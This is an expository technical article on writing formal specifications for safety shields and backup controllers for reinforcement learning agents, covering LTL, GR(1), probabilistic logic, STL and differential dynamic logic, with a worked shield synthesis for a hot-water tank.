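# Specifying safety backup policies for learning agents in temporal logic and other formal languages

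## What a safety backup policy is and how a specification defines one

A safety backup policy is a rule for choosing actions that takes over from a learning agent when the agent's own choice would be unsafe. A specification must state which choices count as unsafe and what the backup must achieve once it has control, precisely enough for a computer to check. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order in which events may happen, is one of the main tools for writing such specifications. It came from program verification, and the idea of a standby controller came from control engineering. Both are older than the deep-learning agents to which researchers now apply them.

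*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is learning to drive and is heading for a cliff. The rule "never cross the edge" is easy to write, but a backup that waited until the car broke it would act too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calculates the stopping distance for one of the simplest backups, a controller that brakes a ground rover as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. By the same formula, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. If the car is 26 metres from the edge and holds its speed for another tenth of a second, it will be 24 metres away and unable to stop in time. The backup therefore has to take over at 26 metres, even though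 nothing has gone wrong yet.

### The agent and the controller behind it

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a function that gives the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in states. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all time steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less.

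This objective includes safety only if the designer puts it into the reward, which is a weak way to ensure it. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them cause harm. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even training with penalties for unsafe actions does not guarantee that the agent will never choose one. This is the reason for the external component. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, call the agent's reward-seeking rule the task policy and the rule that maximises safety the backup policy. A shield checks each action that the task policy proposes, and an override occurs when the shield replaces that action with another.

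Control engineers call this layout the Simplex architecture. Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. A checker can quickly confirm that the fast program's output is in order, and a guarded interface stops that program from adding, deleting or altering items. If the output fails the check or comes late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

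A steering command has no such test of correctness, so Simplex uses a weaker one. It checks whether the system would still be within the range that the trusted controller can handle after the command, and rejects the command if it might not be. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which have been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay inside the secondary controller's flight envelope.

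Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers in operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to systems with deep-learning components. In that paper, engineers design the switching rule separately for each system. With a formal specification, an engineer can instead derive the rule from a statement of what must not happen.

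### Propositions, traces and temporal operators

The formulas in such a specification are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a state, so a hazard that no proposition describes cannot appear in any formula. A labelling function gives each state a label, the set of propositions that hold in it. The sequence of labels for the states a system passes through is its trace, and the specification defines which traces are allowed. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use the example of an office robot, with one proposition for each of five rooms, true when the robot is in that room, and another that is true when the conference room is busy. The robot's trace starts with the label {storage room, busy} and later alternates between {office 1, busy} and {office 2, busy}.

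Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which dates from 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- *Always*, written G. G(busy → ¬conference) means that the robot is never in the conference room while the room is busy.
- *Eventually*, written F. F(breakroom) means that the robot is in the break room at least once, now or later.
- *Next*, written X. G(office1 → X ¬office1) means that the robot never spends two steps running in office 1.
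- *Until*, written U. (¬breakroom) U office1 means that the robot keeps out of the break room until it reaches office 1, and that it does reach office 1.

The operators can be nested, so G F office1 requires the robot to visit office 1 infinitely often. Brackets can change a formula's meaning, and Manganaris and colleagues print the conference-room rule without them. Under the usual convention that "always" binds more tightly than "implies", the rule as printed means only that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start.

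### Safety, liveness and the monitor

Most of this work relies on the distinction between safety and liveness properties that Alpern and Schneider drew in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the property. Kupferman and Vardi call this beginning a bad prefix in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*. With a liveness property, every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite run can violate it for certain.

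A requirement to reach a goal becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, but "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", an example from Könighofer and colleagues, is a safety property because a missed deadline can't be made up later. An "until" requirement combines both kinds. Its safety part keeps the robot out of the break room before it reaches office 1, and its liveness part requires the robot to reach office 1. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

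Backup policies deal mostly with the safety half, since a shield needs a definite point at which to block an action. For the other half, Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that keeps the goal attainable, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way, but leaves the agent to reach the goal itself.

Software can translate a safety formula into a monitor automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace label by label and reports a bad prefix. Alshiekh and colleagues work with a hot-water tank whose inlet valve, to limit wear, must stay closed for at least three seconds once it closes:

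G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

With one label per second, a monitor for this rule has five states.

| Monitor state | If the next label is "open" | If the next label is "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Closed for 1 s |
| Closed for 1 s | Violated | Closed for 2 s |
| Closed for 2 s | Violated | Closed for 3 s or more |
| Closed for 3 s or more | Open | Closed for 3 s or more |
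| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The sequence open, closed, open is a bad prefix. The table also shows why the monitor has to run alongside the system, because whether a closed valve may open depends on what happened earlier. Pairing each environment state with a monitor state records that history. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the probability of ever violating the specification then equals the probability of reaching a pair whose monitor state is "violated", so satisfying even an elaborate safety formula reduces to avoiding certain states. Kupferman and Vardi proved that the size of an automaton for all the bad prefixes of an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. For the formulas people naturally write, they found a much smaller automaton that still detects every violation, though sometimes a little late.

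A monitor alone would let the car go over the cliff, because a finite run is a bad prefix only if no logically possible continuation satisfies the formula, and many such continuations are physically impossible. After the label "one metre from the edge at 20 metres per second", the formula still allows the next label to be "stopped". Abate, Feron and Coogan make the same point about physical systems in general in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*: by the time a monitor detects an approaching violation, it may be too late for the system to avoid it. The monitor therefore needs to be combined with an environment model, a simplified description of how the world may respond to each action. Together they determine the winning region, the states from which the system can keep to the specification whichever of the modelled responses occur. Algorithms find this region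 by solving a game between the system and its environment.

### Four questions for a complete specification

A complete specification of a backup policy defines when the backup takes over, what it must achieve, what it may assume about the environment, and when control returns. A formula that only rules out bad traces leaves much of this open. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots that was tested on a surveillance drone, defines all four explicitly.

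The designer marks out a region of safe states and, inside it, a smaller "safer" region. At a fixed interval Δ, a decision module computes every state the drone could reach within 2Δ under any commands. If any of those states lies outside the safe region, the safe controller takes over. The test looks 2Δ ahead because the module checks only once per interval, and the safe controller must run at least once before the drone can leave the safe region. Because the test covers all possible commands, it requires no knowledge of the untrusted controller, but it also triggers a switch when that controller was about to turn the drone away anyway. The rover's rule in Phan and colleagues is less cautious, switching only if the particular command would take the rover, within one step, to a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

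Once in charge, the safe controller must keep the drone in the safe region forever, which restricts what the designer may call safe. For the car, the region has to be something like "stopping distance shorter than the distance to the edge". "On the near side of the edge" is too broad, because no controller can keep a fast car there from one metre away. Desai and colleagues also require the safe controller to bring the drone into the safer region in finite time and keep it there for at least Δ. Their safety theorem does not use this requirement, but without it the backup might fly the drone indefinitely and the patrol would never resume.

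The assumptions for the drone are strong: obstacles stand still at positions the designer knows beforehand, there is no wind, and the position estimates are accurate within bounds. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues assume an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, no inflow while it is closed, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litres per second. In the game from which they compute the shield, the shield wins any run in which the tank departs from these figures, so the guarantee lapses at that point.

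In the traditional Simplex design, Phan and colleagues note, the backup never returned control. The basic procedure of Abate and colleagues works the same way, though they add that the untrusted controller could resume once the system is back in the region where the backup is sure to succeed, and that the guarantee would still hold even if that controller erred again. Desai and colleagues return control once the drone is in the safer region, from which no commands can take it out of the safe region within 2Δ. The margin between the two regions prevents rapid switching, but a wider margin means more time under the slower, more cautious controller, and they leave the width to the programmer. A shield that checks every action usually overrides for only one step, then checks the task policy's next proposal.

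### Computing the fallback or naming it

The full specification of the water tank has four clauses: the level must stay above 0 litres, the level must stay below 100 litres, the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened, and it must stay closed for three seconds once closed. No clause says what to do in an emergency. From these clauses and the flow figures, the procedure of Alshiekh and colleagues produced a shield that blocks the valve from opening whenever the tank holds more than 93 litres. The limit is 93 because up to 6 litres could flow in during the three seconds the valve must stay open, with no outflow, so a tank that starts at 94 litres could reach 100. Computing the backup from only a statement of what must never happen is attractive because the designer does not have to foresee how the rules interact.

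Other specifications name the fallback directly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. The rover's full braking is another example. Engineers can inspect and test a single manoeuvre far more easily than a computed strategy. They still have to establish which states it works from, and there may be fewer of these than states from which *some* course of action would work. If a tank might overflow, the fallback could be to close the valve, but doing so one second after the valve has opened breaks the wear rule, and keeping it closed permanently lets the tank run dry. A system can also use both approaches. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, for a system that has ended up outside its computed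 winning region.

### Where the shield sits

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield (older term: preemptive shield) gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. A post-shield (or post-posed shield) sits between the agent and the environment, lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the pre-shield and the post-shield as functions. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of an eventual violation after action a in state s, given the safest possible behaviour from then on. Let δ be the highest risk that the designer accepts, which is zero for an absolute guarantee. The pre-shield returns the set of actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ δ. The post-shield returns a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ and otherwise returns f(s, a), where f is a fallback function that the user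 supplies. This function can return a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most.

With a post-shield, f is the backup policy. A pre-shield has no separate backup policy, because the task policy makes the final choice from the list. The shield effectively decides only when the list has shrunk to one action. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield can be added to a finished agent that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, and the post-shield takes the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps any override as close as possible to the agent's preference.

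The pre-shield's list of allowed actions can be empty. Pranger and Könighofer then have it offer the least risky actions available, which is sensible but no longer keeps the risk below δ. Under an absolute guarantee, the list is empty only if the system started outside the winning region or the environment has behaved differently from the model, since every state in the region has at least one safe action. If the designer tolerates some risk, bad luck can also bring the system to a state where the list is empty.

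## Choosing a specification language

Ordinary LTL is enough for the water tank. Other requirements on a backup involve probabilities, distances in metres, or goals with no fixed deadline, and researchers have developed languages for each. More expressive languages tend to need a more detailed environment model or more computation to turn a formula into a working shield.

### A deadline of 30 steps

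Goodall and Belardinelli test their method on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen. One of their rules is that after picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps:

G(diver → F≤30 surface)

Here F≤30 is shorthand for "now or within the next 30 steps". In plain LTL, F≤30 surface becomes surface ∨ X surface ∨ XX surface and so on, up to 30 X's. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, so a monitor automaton can detect every violation.

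The monitor has one state for "no diver waiting" and 30 countdown states, from 30 steps left down to 1. Picking up a diver under water starts the countdown. Each further step under water lowers it by one, and surfacing returns the monitor to "no diver waiting". If the submarine spends another step under water when the countdown is at 1, it breaks the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli give this total of 31 states in their main text. Their appendix gives 32, which matches the count with the "violated" state included.

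The monitor needs only one countdown even if the submarine picks up more divers before surfacing, because surfacing by the earliest deadline meets the later ones too. If the rule instead required the submarine to be at the surface *exactly* 30 steps after each pickup, the monitor would have to record which of the last 30 steps included a pickup. There are 2³⁰ possibilities, more than a billion, although the formula is no longer than before.

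The shield combines the countdown with the environment model to calculate when to act. If surfacing from the present depth takes 12 steps, the backup must take over with at least 12 steps left.

Without the deadline, the rule becomes G(diver → F surface), a liveness property. Its automaton needs only two states, "no diver waiting" and "diver waiting", compared with the monitor's 31. A run satisfies the rule if it visits "no diver waiting" infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition. However, this automaton gives the shield no definite time to act.

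### Automata and finite traces

A safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes. Every LTL safety property is regular, but some regular safety properties have no LTL formula. Suppose a robot must test its brakes at every tenth step and may also test them in between. An automaton can specify this by counting steps in cycles of ten, but no LTL formula can. The formula "test now, and after every test, test again ten steps later" would also require the robot to repeat its voluntary tests.

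Goodall and Belardinelli's method accepts any regular safety property as input, so an engineer can draw the automaton directly and see its size from the start. Rules in this form are harder to combine than formulas, which need only an "and" between them. Running the brake monitor alongside the diver monitor takes up to 10 × 31 = 310 states.

LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, suits tasks that end, such as a training episode or a delivery flight. It has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on a trace with a last step, so "eventually" means "by the last step". Its formulas translate into ordinary finite automata, which are easier to work with than automata for infinite runs, although in the worst case a deterministic automaton is still doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

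Formulas can change meaning on finite traces. G F office1 requires the robot to visit office 1 infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that the robot is there at the last step, where "eventually" can refer only to that step. The rule G(office1 → X ¬office1) prevents the robot from spending two consecutive steps in office 1. On a finite trace, it also prevents the robot from finishing there, because X requires a next step. LTLf's "weak next" operator avoids this problem because it holds automatically at the last step.

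Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, used a finite-trace logic to specify tasks for two robot arms that cooked and served hot dogs. The serving arm eventually had to serve, but only after detecting a customer and a finished hot dog. The researchers translated each task into an automaton and looked for trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task. The conditions for entering a trap state became constraints for a safety filter, which changed the learned action as little as possible. They derived both the agent's reward and the limits on its behaviour from one formula.

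### GR(1): assumptions and recurring goals

A backup often depends on the environment doing its part. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that gives such assumptions a fixed place. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to specify shields. The variables are all true-or-false. The environment sets some of them and the system sets the rest. Every specification has this form, with e for the environment and s for the system:

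(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ)

- θ is a condition on the starting values.
- ρ is a rule about single steps. It may mention only the present and next values of the variables. ρᵉ describes how the world can respond, and ρˢ describes what the system may do.
- Each J is a condition on the present values that must hold infinitely often.
- The arrow makes everything on the right conditional on everything on the left. If an assumption fails, the formula no longer requires anything of the system.

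Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Methane in the mine could explode if the pump runs. Three of their rules are:

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)

The third is an assumption that high water and methane never occur together. Without it, the first two could require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, and no strategy could satisfy them. A synthesis tool would then report that the specification is not realisable, and the engineer would learn that the design relies on an assumption about methane.

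Their recurring goal is that high water must always be cleared eventually. The environment could prevent this by keeping methane in the mine forever, so they add the assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which promises two consecutive steps without methane again and again. It has to be two because, in their model, the water is sure to drop only after the pump has run for two steps in a row. (Repairing an assumption that turns out to be false in operation is a separate problem.)

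GR(1) has no built-in deadlines, so the engineer has to add a timer as extra variables to state the diver rule. Five Boolean variables are enough, because their 2⁵ = 32 combinations cover the monitor's 31 working states.

### Why full LTL is so expensive

Synthesis from an arbitrary LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton whose states record which parts of the formula still have to come true. With n parts, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. This automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that one label can lead to several next states, and it accepts a run if any of the resulting paths meets its acceptance condition. A controller has to act before it can know which path that is, so the software builds a deterministic automaton that follows all the paths at once. Its states are based on sets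 of the old states, which adds the second exponential.

Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty in general, because some short formulas have no small strategy. For example, a door controller might read any number of n-bit codes, then one final code, and have to open the door exactly when the final code was among the earlier ones. A formula for this can compare codes bit by bit, so its length is polynomial in n. But the controller must store which of the 2ⁿ codes it has already read, and it needs a separate memory state for each of the 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets. That is about 4.3 billion states for 5-bit codes and about 18 billion billion for 6-bit codes.

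GR(1) avoids both translations. Its rules mention only present values, next values and conditions that recur, so the variables themselves serve as the states of the game. Georgescu and colleagues point out that synthesis then takes time polynomial in the number of states. But v Boolean variables give 2ᵛ states. The mine pump's three variables give 8, while a specification with 40 variables has about a trillion. The door controller would need a separate variable for each possible code, so the number of variables would blow up instead, though the engineer would see this in the specification. Tools can often handle far more states than they could list, because they represent large sets of states by compact formulas.

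### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements are easy to write but impossible for a given monitor to enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program step by step and halting it when it is about to break a policy.

Such a monitor observes only a single run, so it can't enforce a policy that compares runs. This excludes information-flow policies, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done with a different secret. The monitor also has no information about the program's future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that later steps might make up for. Finally, if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property by definition.

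Schneider adds that the converse is false. The diver rule, for example, is a safety property, but if the submarine's program is halted at step 29, time keeps passing and the submarine does not surface.

He also notes that ruling out more runs can never violate a safety property. A robot that never leaves its dock may therefore satisfy a safety specification, and the specification alone gives no reason to prefer a more useful fallback.

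Shields replace actions as well as blocking them. Schneider wrote that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one was "not materially different" from halting. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors with more freedom to edit can enforce more properties. Monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, meaning one where an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. For example, a bank may require its program to eventually log every withdrawal. The monitor can hold back each withdrawal until the program produces the log entry and then release both, so a withdrawal without a log entry never goes through.

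A monitor can hold back bank transactions, but this doesn't work for vehicles, which keep moving while the monitor waits. A backup for a physical system therefore relies on a model of the environment. Schneider's theorem does not cover mechanisms with information about possible futures, and he left open how much they could enforce.

### Enforcing liveness with strategy templates

Even with a model, most shields, including the one by Georgescu and colleagues, only ensure that a goal stays achievable, so the agent may put off reaching it forever.

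In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a post-shield that makes the agent reach such goals. It works for all omega-regular objectives, which are the sets of infinite runs that finite automata can recognise. Every LTL formula describes such a set, but Manganaris and colleagues note that the automata can express more than LTL can. Anand and colleagues use parity automata, which assign each state a number, called its colour, and accept a run if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even.

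Their algorithm solves a game on the environment's transition graph and produces a *strategy template*, which describes many winning strategies at once by marking three kinds of action:

- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- It may take a *co-live* action only finitely often.
- A *live group* is a set of actions that lead towards a goal. If the agent keeps returning to states where these actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

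The task policy must be stochastic, giving each action a probability. At every step, the shield sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero. It subtracts γ from a co-live action's probability for each time the agent has taken that action. It adds γ to the probability of each action in a live group for every visit to the group's states since the agent last used the group. It then rescales the results to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

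Suppose a robot's policy gives "stay" a probability of 0.9 and "go to the charger" 0.1, and going to the charger is the only action in a live group. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the probability of going rises to 0.55 after ten visits without a move to the charger. After 170 such visits, the probability of "stay" falls to the threshold θ and the robot has to go. With γ = 1, this takes 17 visits. An operator can change γ while the robot is running, for instance when the battery is low.

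Anand and colleagues proved that every shielded run from the winning region satisfies the objective, either with certainty or with probability 1, depending on how the game treats chance. The shield needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. They also proved that, for any fixed number of steps, a small enough γ leaves the agent's behaviour almost unchanged. They present this as minimal interference, but it is also a weakness in a backup policy, because the shield can satisfy "eventually" and still delay the goal beyond any period that matters to the operator.

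In their experiments, a robot moved through 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side, following a policy trained for reward alone. They compared the shield with a simple alternative that adds randomness to the policy so that the robot eventually reaches the goal region by chance. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the goal region much more often. They could not test the most similar existing shields because the software was not accessible. In a second test, they trained a simulated lunar lander to touch down safely anywhere and used the shield to make it land on the pad. They provide recordings of this test but no success rates.

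### Probabilities

If some risk is unavoidable, a probabilistic temporal logic can put a bound on it. Such a logic has an operator P that compares the chance of an event with a threshold. Its position matters, as two versions of the diver rule show:

P≥0.99 [G(diver → F≤30 surface)]

G(diver → P≥0.99 [F≤30 surface])

The upper formula requires a 99% chance that the submarine meets every deadline in the run, while the lower one requires a 99% chance of meeting the deadline after each pickup. With 100 pickups and independent outcomes, the lower formula allows the chance of meeting all the deadlines to fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. PCTL, the most common of these logics, can express only the lower form.

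Checking such a formula takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model must include the transition probabilities. Bansal's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* explains a limit on learning them from experience. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms will, with high probability, output a clearly suboptimal policy only a limited number of times. That number depends on the problem's size and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown probabilities. No algorithm can offer this guarantee for safety specifications in general. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, an agent that repeats it forever is certain to cause one eventually, yet 10,000 trials have a 99% chance of showing nothing wrong.

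Goodall and Belardinelli obtain guarantees for unknown environments by assuming that if an action's eventual risk is too high, its risk within some fixed number of steps is also too high. For example, a submarine that stays down too long runs out of oxygen within a known time.

### Physical quantities

Signal temporal logic, or STL, describes quantities that vary continuously over time. Its basic statements compare a measured value with a threshold, and its temporal operators have time intervals. If "at the surface" means a depth of at most 1 metre, then F[0,30] (depth ≤ 1) means that the submarine reaches the surface within 30 seconds.

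STL also gives each formula a robustness score, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it. The rules for calculating it are short:

- The score of "value ≥ c" is the value minus c, and the score of "value ≤ c" is c minus the value.
- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller score, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.

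If the submarine's shallowest depth during the 30 seconds is 4 metres, it scores 1 − 4 = −3, a miss by 3 metres. If it reaches the surface, it scores +1. A positive score is a safety margin, because the formula still holds if every measured difference is off by less than the score. A backup could take over when the predicted margin becomes too small.

The score can mislead, though. It depends on a single worst or best moment, and it is the same whether the submarine surfaces after 5 seconds or after 29. An "and" between a distance and an angle compares metres with degrees. True-or-false conditions can hide the size of a violation, although the verdict is still correct. Suppose the engineer represents "diver on board" as a signal that is 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. "Diver implies surface in time" means "no diver, or surface in time", so its score is the larger of the two parts' scores.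 With a diver on board, "no diver" scores −0.5, so the formula can never score lower than that, even if the submarine misses the surface by 100 metres. Giving the signal a much wider range than the depth avoids this.

Scoring a recorded signal requires little computation and no environment model, but choosing actions that keep the score positive requires a model, usually equations of motion. A common approach is to solve an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each condition at each time step. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

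Differential dynamic logic includes the equations of motion in the formula. Its formulas contain small programs, and [program] condition means that the condition holds after every possible run of the program. For the car near the cliff, with position x, speed v and acceleration a, a simplified formula is:

canstop → [(((?far; a := drive) ∪ a := −b); move)\*] x < edge

The test ?far lets the car drive on only if it could still stop after one more control interval. The alternative, after the ∪, is to brake with deceleration b. "Move" stands for the equations x′ = v and v′ = a over one interval, and the star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The formula contains the switching rule, the fallback and the physics. A proof of it covers every starting position and speed that satisfies "canstop". No algorithm can decide all such formulas, so engineers often have to guide the proof by hand.

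### Making the choice

| Language | What it can require of a backup | Model needed to enforce it | Cost of compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety LTL | Avoid bad events, meet deadlines | Possible results of each action | Monitor doubly exponential in the formula at worst, usually far smaller |
| Regular safety automata | The same, plus counting in cycles | Possible results of each action | None for one monitor; combining monitors multiplies their states |
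| LTL on finite traces | Finish a task before the run ends | Possible results of each action, and a definite end | Doubly exponential at worst, but with simpler automata |
| GR(1) | Safety and recurring goals under stated assumptions | The assumptions in the formula | Polynomial in the states, which are exponential in the variables |
| Omega-regular objectives | Any mix of safety and liveness that an automaton can express | Transition graph | For templates, exponential in the number of colours |
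| Probabilistic temporal logic | Keep the chance of failure below a bound | Transition probabilities | Polynomial in the size of the model |
| STL | Keep measured quantities within limits, with a margin | Equations of motion | Cheap to score, possibly exponential to optimise |
| Differential dynamic logic | Keep a physical system safe with a named fallback | Differential equations | Proof, often partly by hand |

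The safety fragment of LTL is the best place to start, and an engineer should give every "eventually" a deadline if the application has one. Security engineers did this with the rule that no user may be denied a resource forever, and Schneider cites a version that sets a maximum waiting time. For the submarine, the oxygen supply sets the deadline. Long deadlines require more states, but counting in units of ten steps instead of one reduces the number about tenfold, with some loss of precision.

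A hand-drawn automaton is often clearer than a formula for rules about order or cycles. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file needs only two states, and contracts on the tool calls of language-model agents can use similar rules. Finite-trace logic fits only if the run has a definite end. If an operator may stop the robot at any moment, the backup cannot plan around a deadline of "before the end".

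GR(1)'s extra structure is justified when the backup has recurring duties that depend on the environment behaving in certain ways. GR(1) requires a finite, discrete description of the world, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that systems with complicated continuous motion may not fit such a description. If a recurring duty has no natural deadline and the agent must actually perform it, the engineer needs a mechanism such as strategy templates and must decide how strongly to enforce the duty.

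An engineer should use probabilities only if they come from a credible source, since a formula with a 99% threshold is no more reliable than the model behind it. STL suits systems where the size of the margin matters, and differential dynamic logic suits a simple fallback that must work at every speed and position. The languages also combine well. For example, a threshold on measured depth can define the proposition "surface", and a 31-state monitor can then check the deadline.

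## Computing the backup from a specification and a model

Shield synthesis means computing a shield automatically from a specification and an environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it for learning agents from earlier work on reactive systems, programs that continually respond to inputs. Their procedure translates the formula into a monitor automaton, combines the automaton with the environment model to form a game, and solves the game to find the safe actions. The hot-water tank example is small enough to work through these steps by hand.

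The water level must stay between 0 and 100 litres. Inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, outflow is 0 to 1 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer does not know. The agent has to learn this relationship to save energy, but the shield's model leaves the heater out. The computation needed for synthesis therefore depends only on the specification and the parts of the world that matter to it, which can be far simpler than what the agent has to learn.

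### Turning the tank into a game

With both wear rules included, the valve's monitor grows from four working states to six: open for one second, two seconds, or at least three seconds, and closed for the same three durations. A level outside the permitted range now also leads to the "violated" state.

The environment model divides the level into 100 bands of one litre. In one second with the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out, so the level rises by 0 to 2 litres. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre. The model gives no probabilities for these outcomes. It only has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can happen in the real tank. Leaving out a possible event can make the shield unsafe, and including events that can't happen makes the shield too cautious.

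Combining the six monitor states with the 100 levels gives 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for all violations and another for all runs in which the tank departs from the model, which gives the 602 states they report.

The game has two players, the system and the environment. Every second, the system chooses a valve setting, and then the environment chooses any change in level that the model allows. The environment wins if the run ever reaches the violation state. People who draw hot water are not trying to empty the tank, but a strategy that wins against a hostile opponent also works for any other pattern of use within the same limits.

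### Removing the losing states

The algorithm works backwards from the violation state. It starts with the set W₀ of all other states and repeatedly shrinks it:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action after which every possible response leads to a state in Wₖ

The computation stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining states are the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that, with suitable bookkeeping, this takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

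In the water tank, the six states at level 0 drop out at once because the tank is already dry. Among the other 594 states, the algorithm removes these, counting in whole litres:

| Valve | Levels removed in round 1 | Levels removed in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 s | 98, 99 | 96, 97 |
| Open for 2 s | 98, 99 | None |
| Open for 3 s or more | None | None |
| Closed for 1 s | 1 | 2 |
| Closed for 2 s | 1 | None |
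| Closed for 3 s or more | None | None |

If the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98, the valve must stay open for another second. In that second 2 litres could flow in with no outflow, so the environment can force an overflow, and the algorithm removes this state in round 1. If the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96, the next second is safe, but it could end with the valve open for two seconds and the level at 98. The algorithm has already removed that state, so it removes the state at 96 in round 2. Round 3 removes nothing, and the algorithm stops with 585 winning states.

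In all nine states in the table, the valve cannot change yet, so the system has no choice. A tank at 99 litres whose valve can change is still in the winning region because the valve can close or stay closed.

### Reading off the safe actions

An action is safe if every response that the model allows leads to a state in the winning region. For a valve that is free to change, this gives four limits:

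| Valve | Safe to change | Safe to leave as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 s or more | Open at 93 litres or less | At 2 litres or more |
| Open for 3 s or more | Close at 4 litres or more | At 97 litres or less |

The valve may open only when the level is at most 93 litres, because up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close again. Looking one step ahead in the game is enough to find this limit, since opening at 94 could lead to the removed state at 96, while opening at 93 leads to 95 at most.

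The lower limit works the same way. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the level can fall to 3, 2 and then 1. The valve can then open, and the level falls no further because at least 1 litre per second flows in and at most 1 flows out. If the valve closes at 3 litres, the level can fall to 2, 1 and then 0. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits, 93 and 4, for their computed shield.

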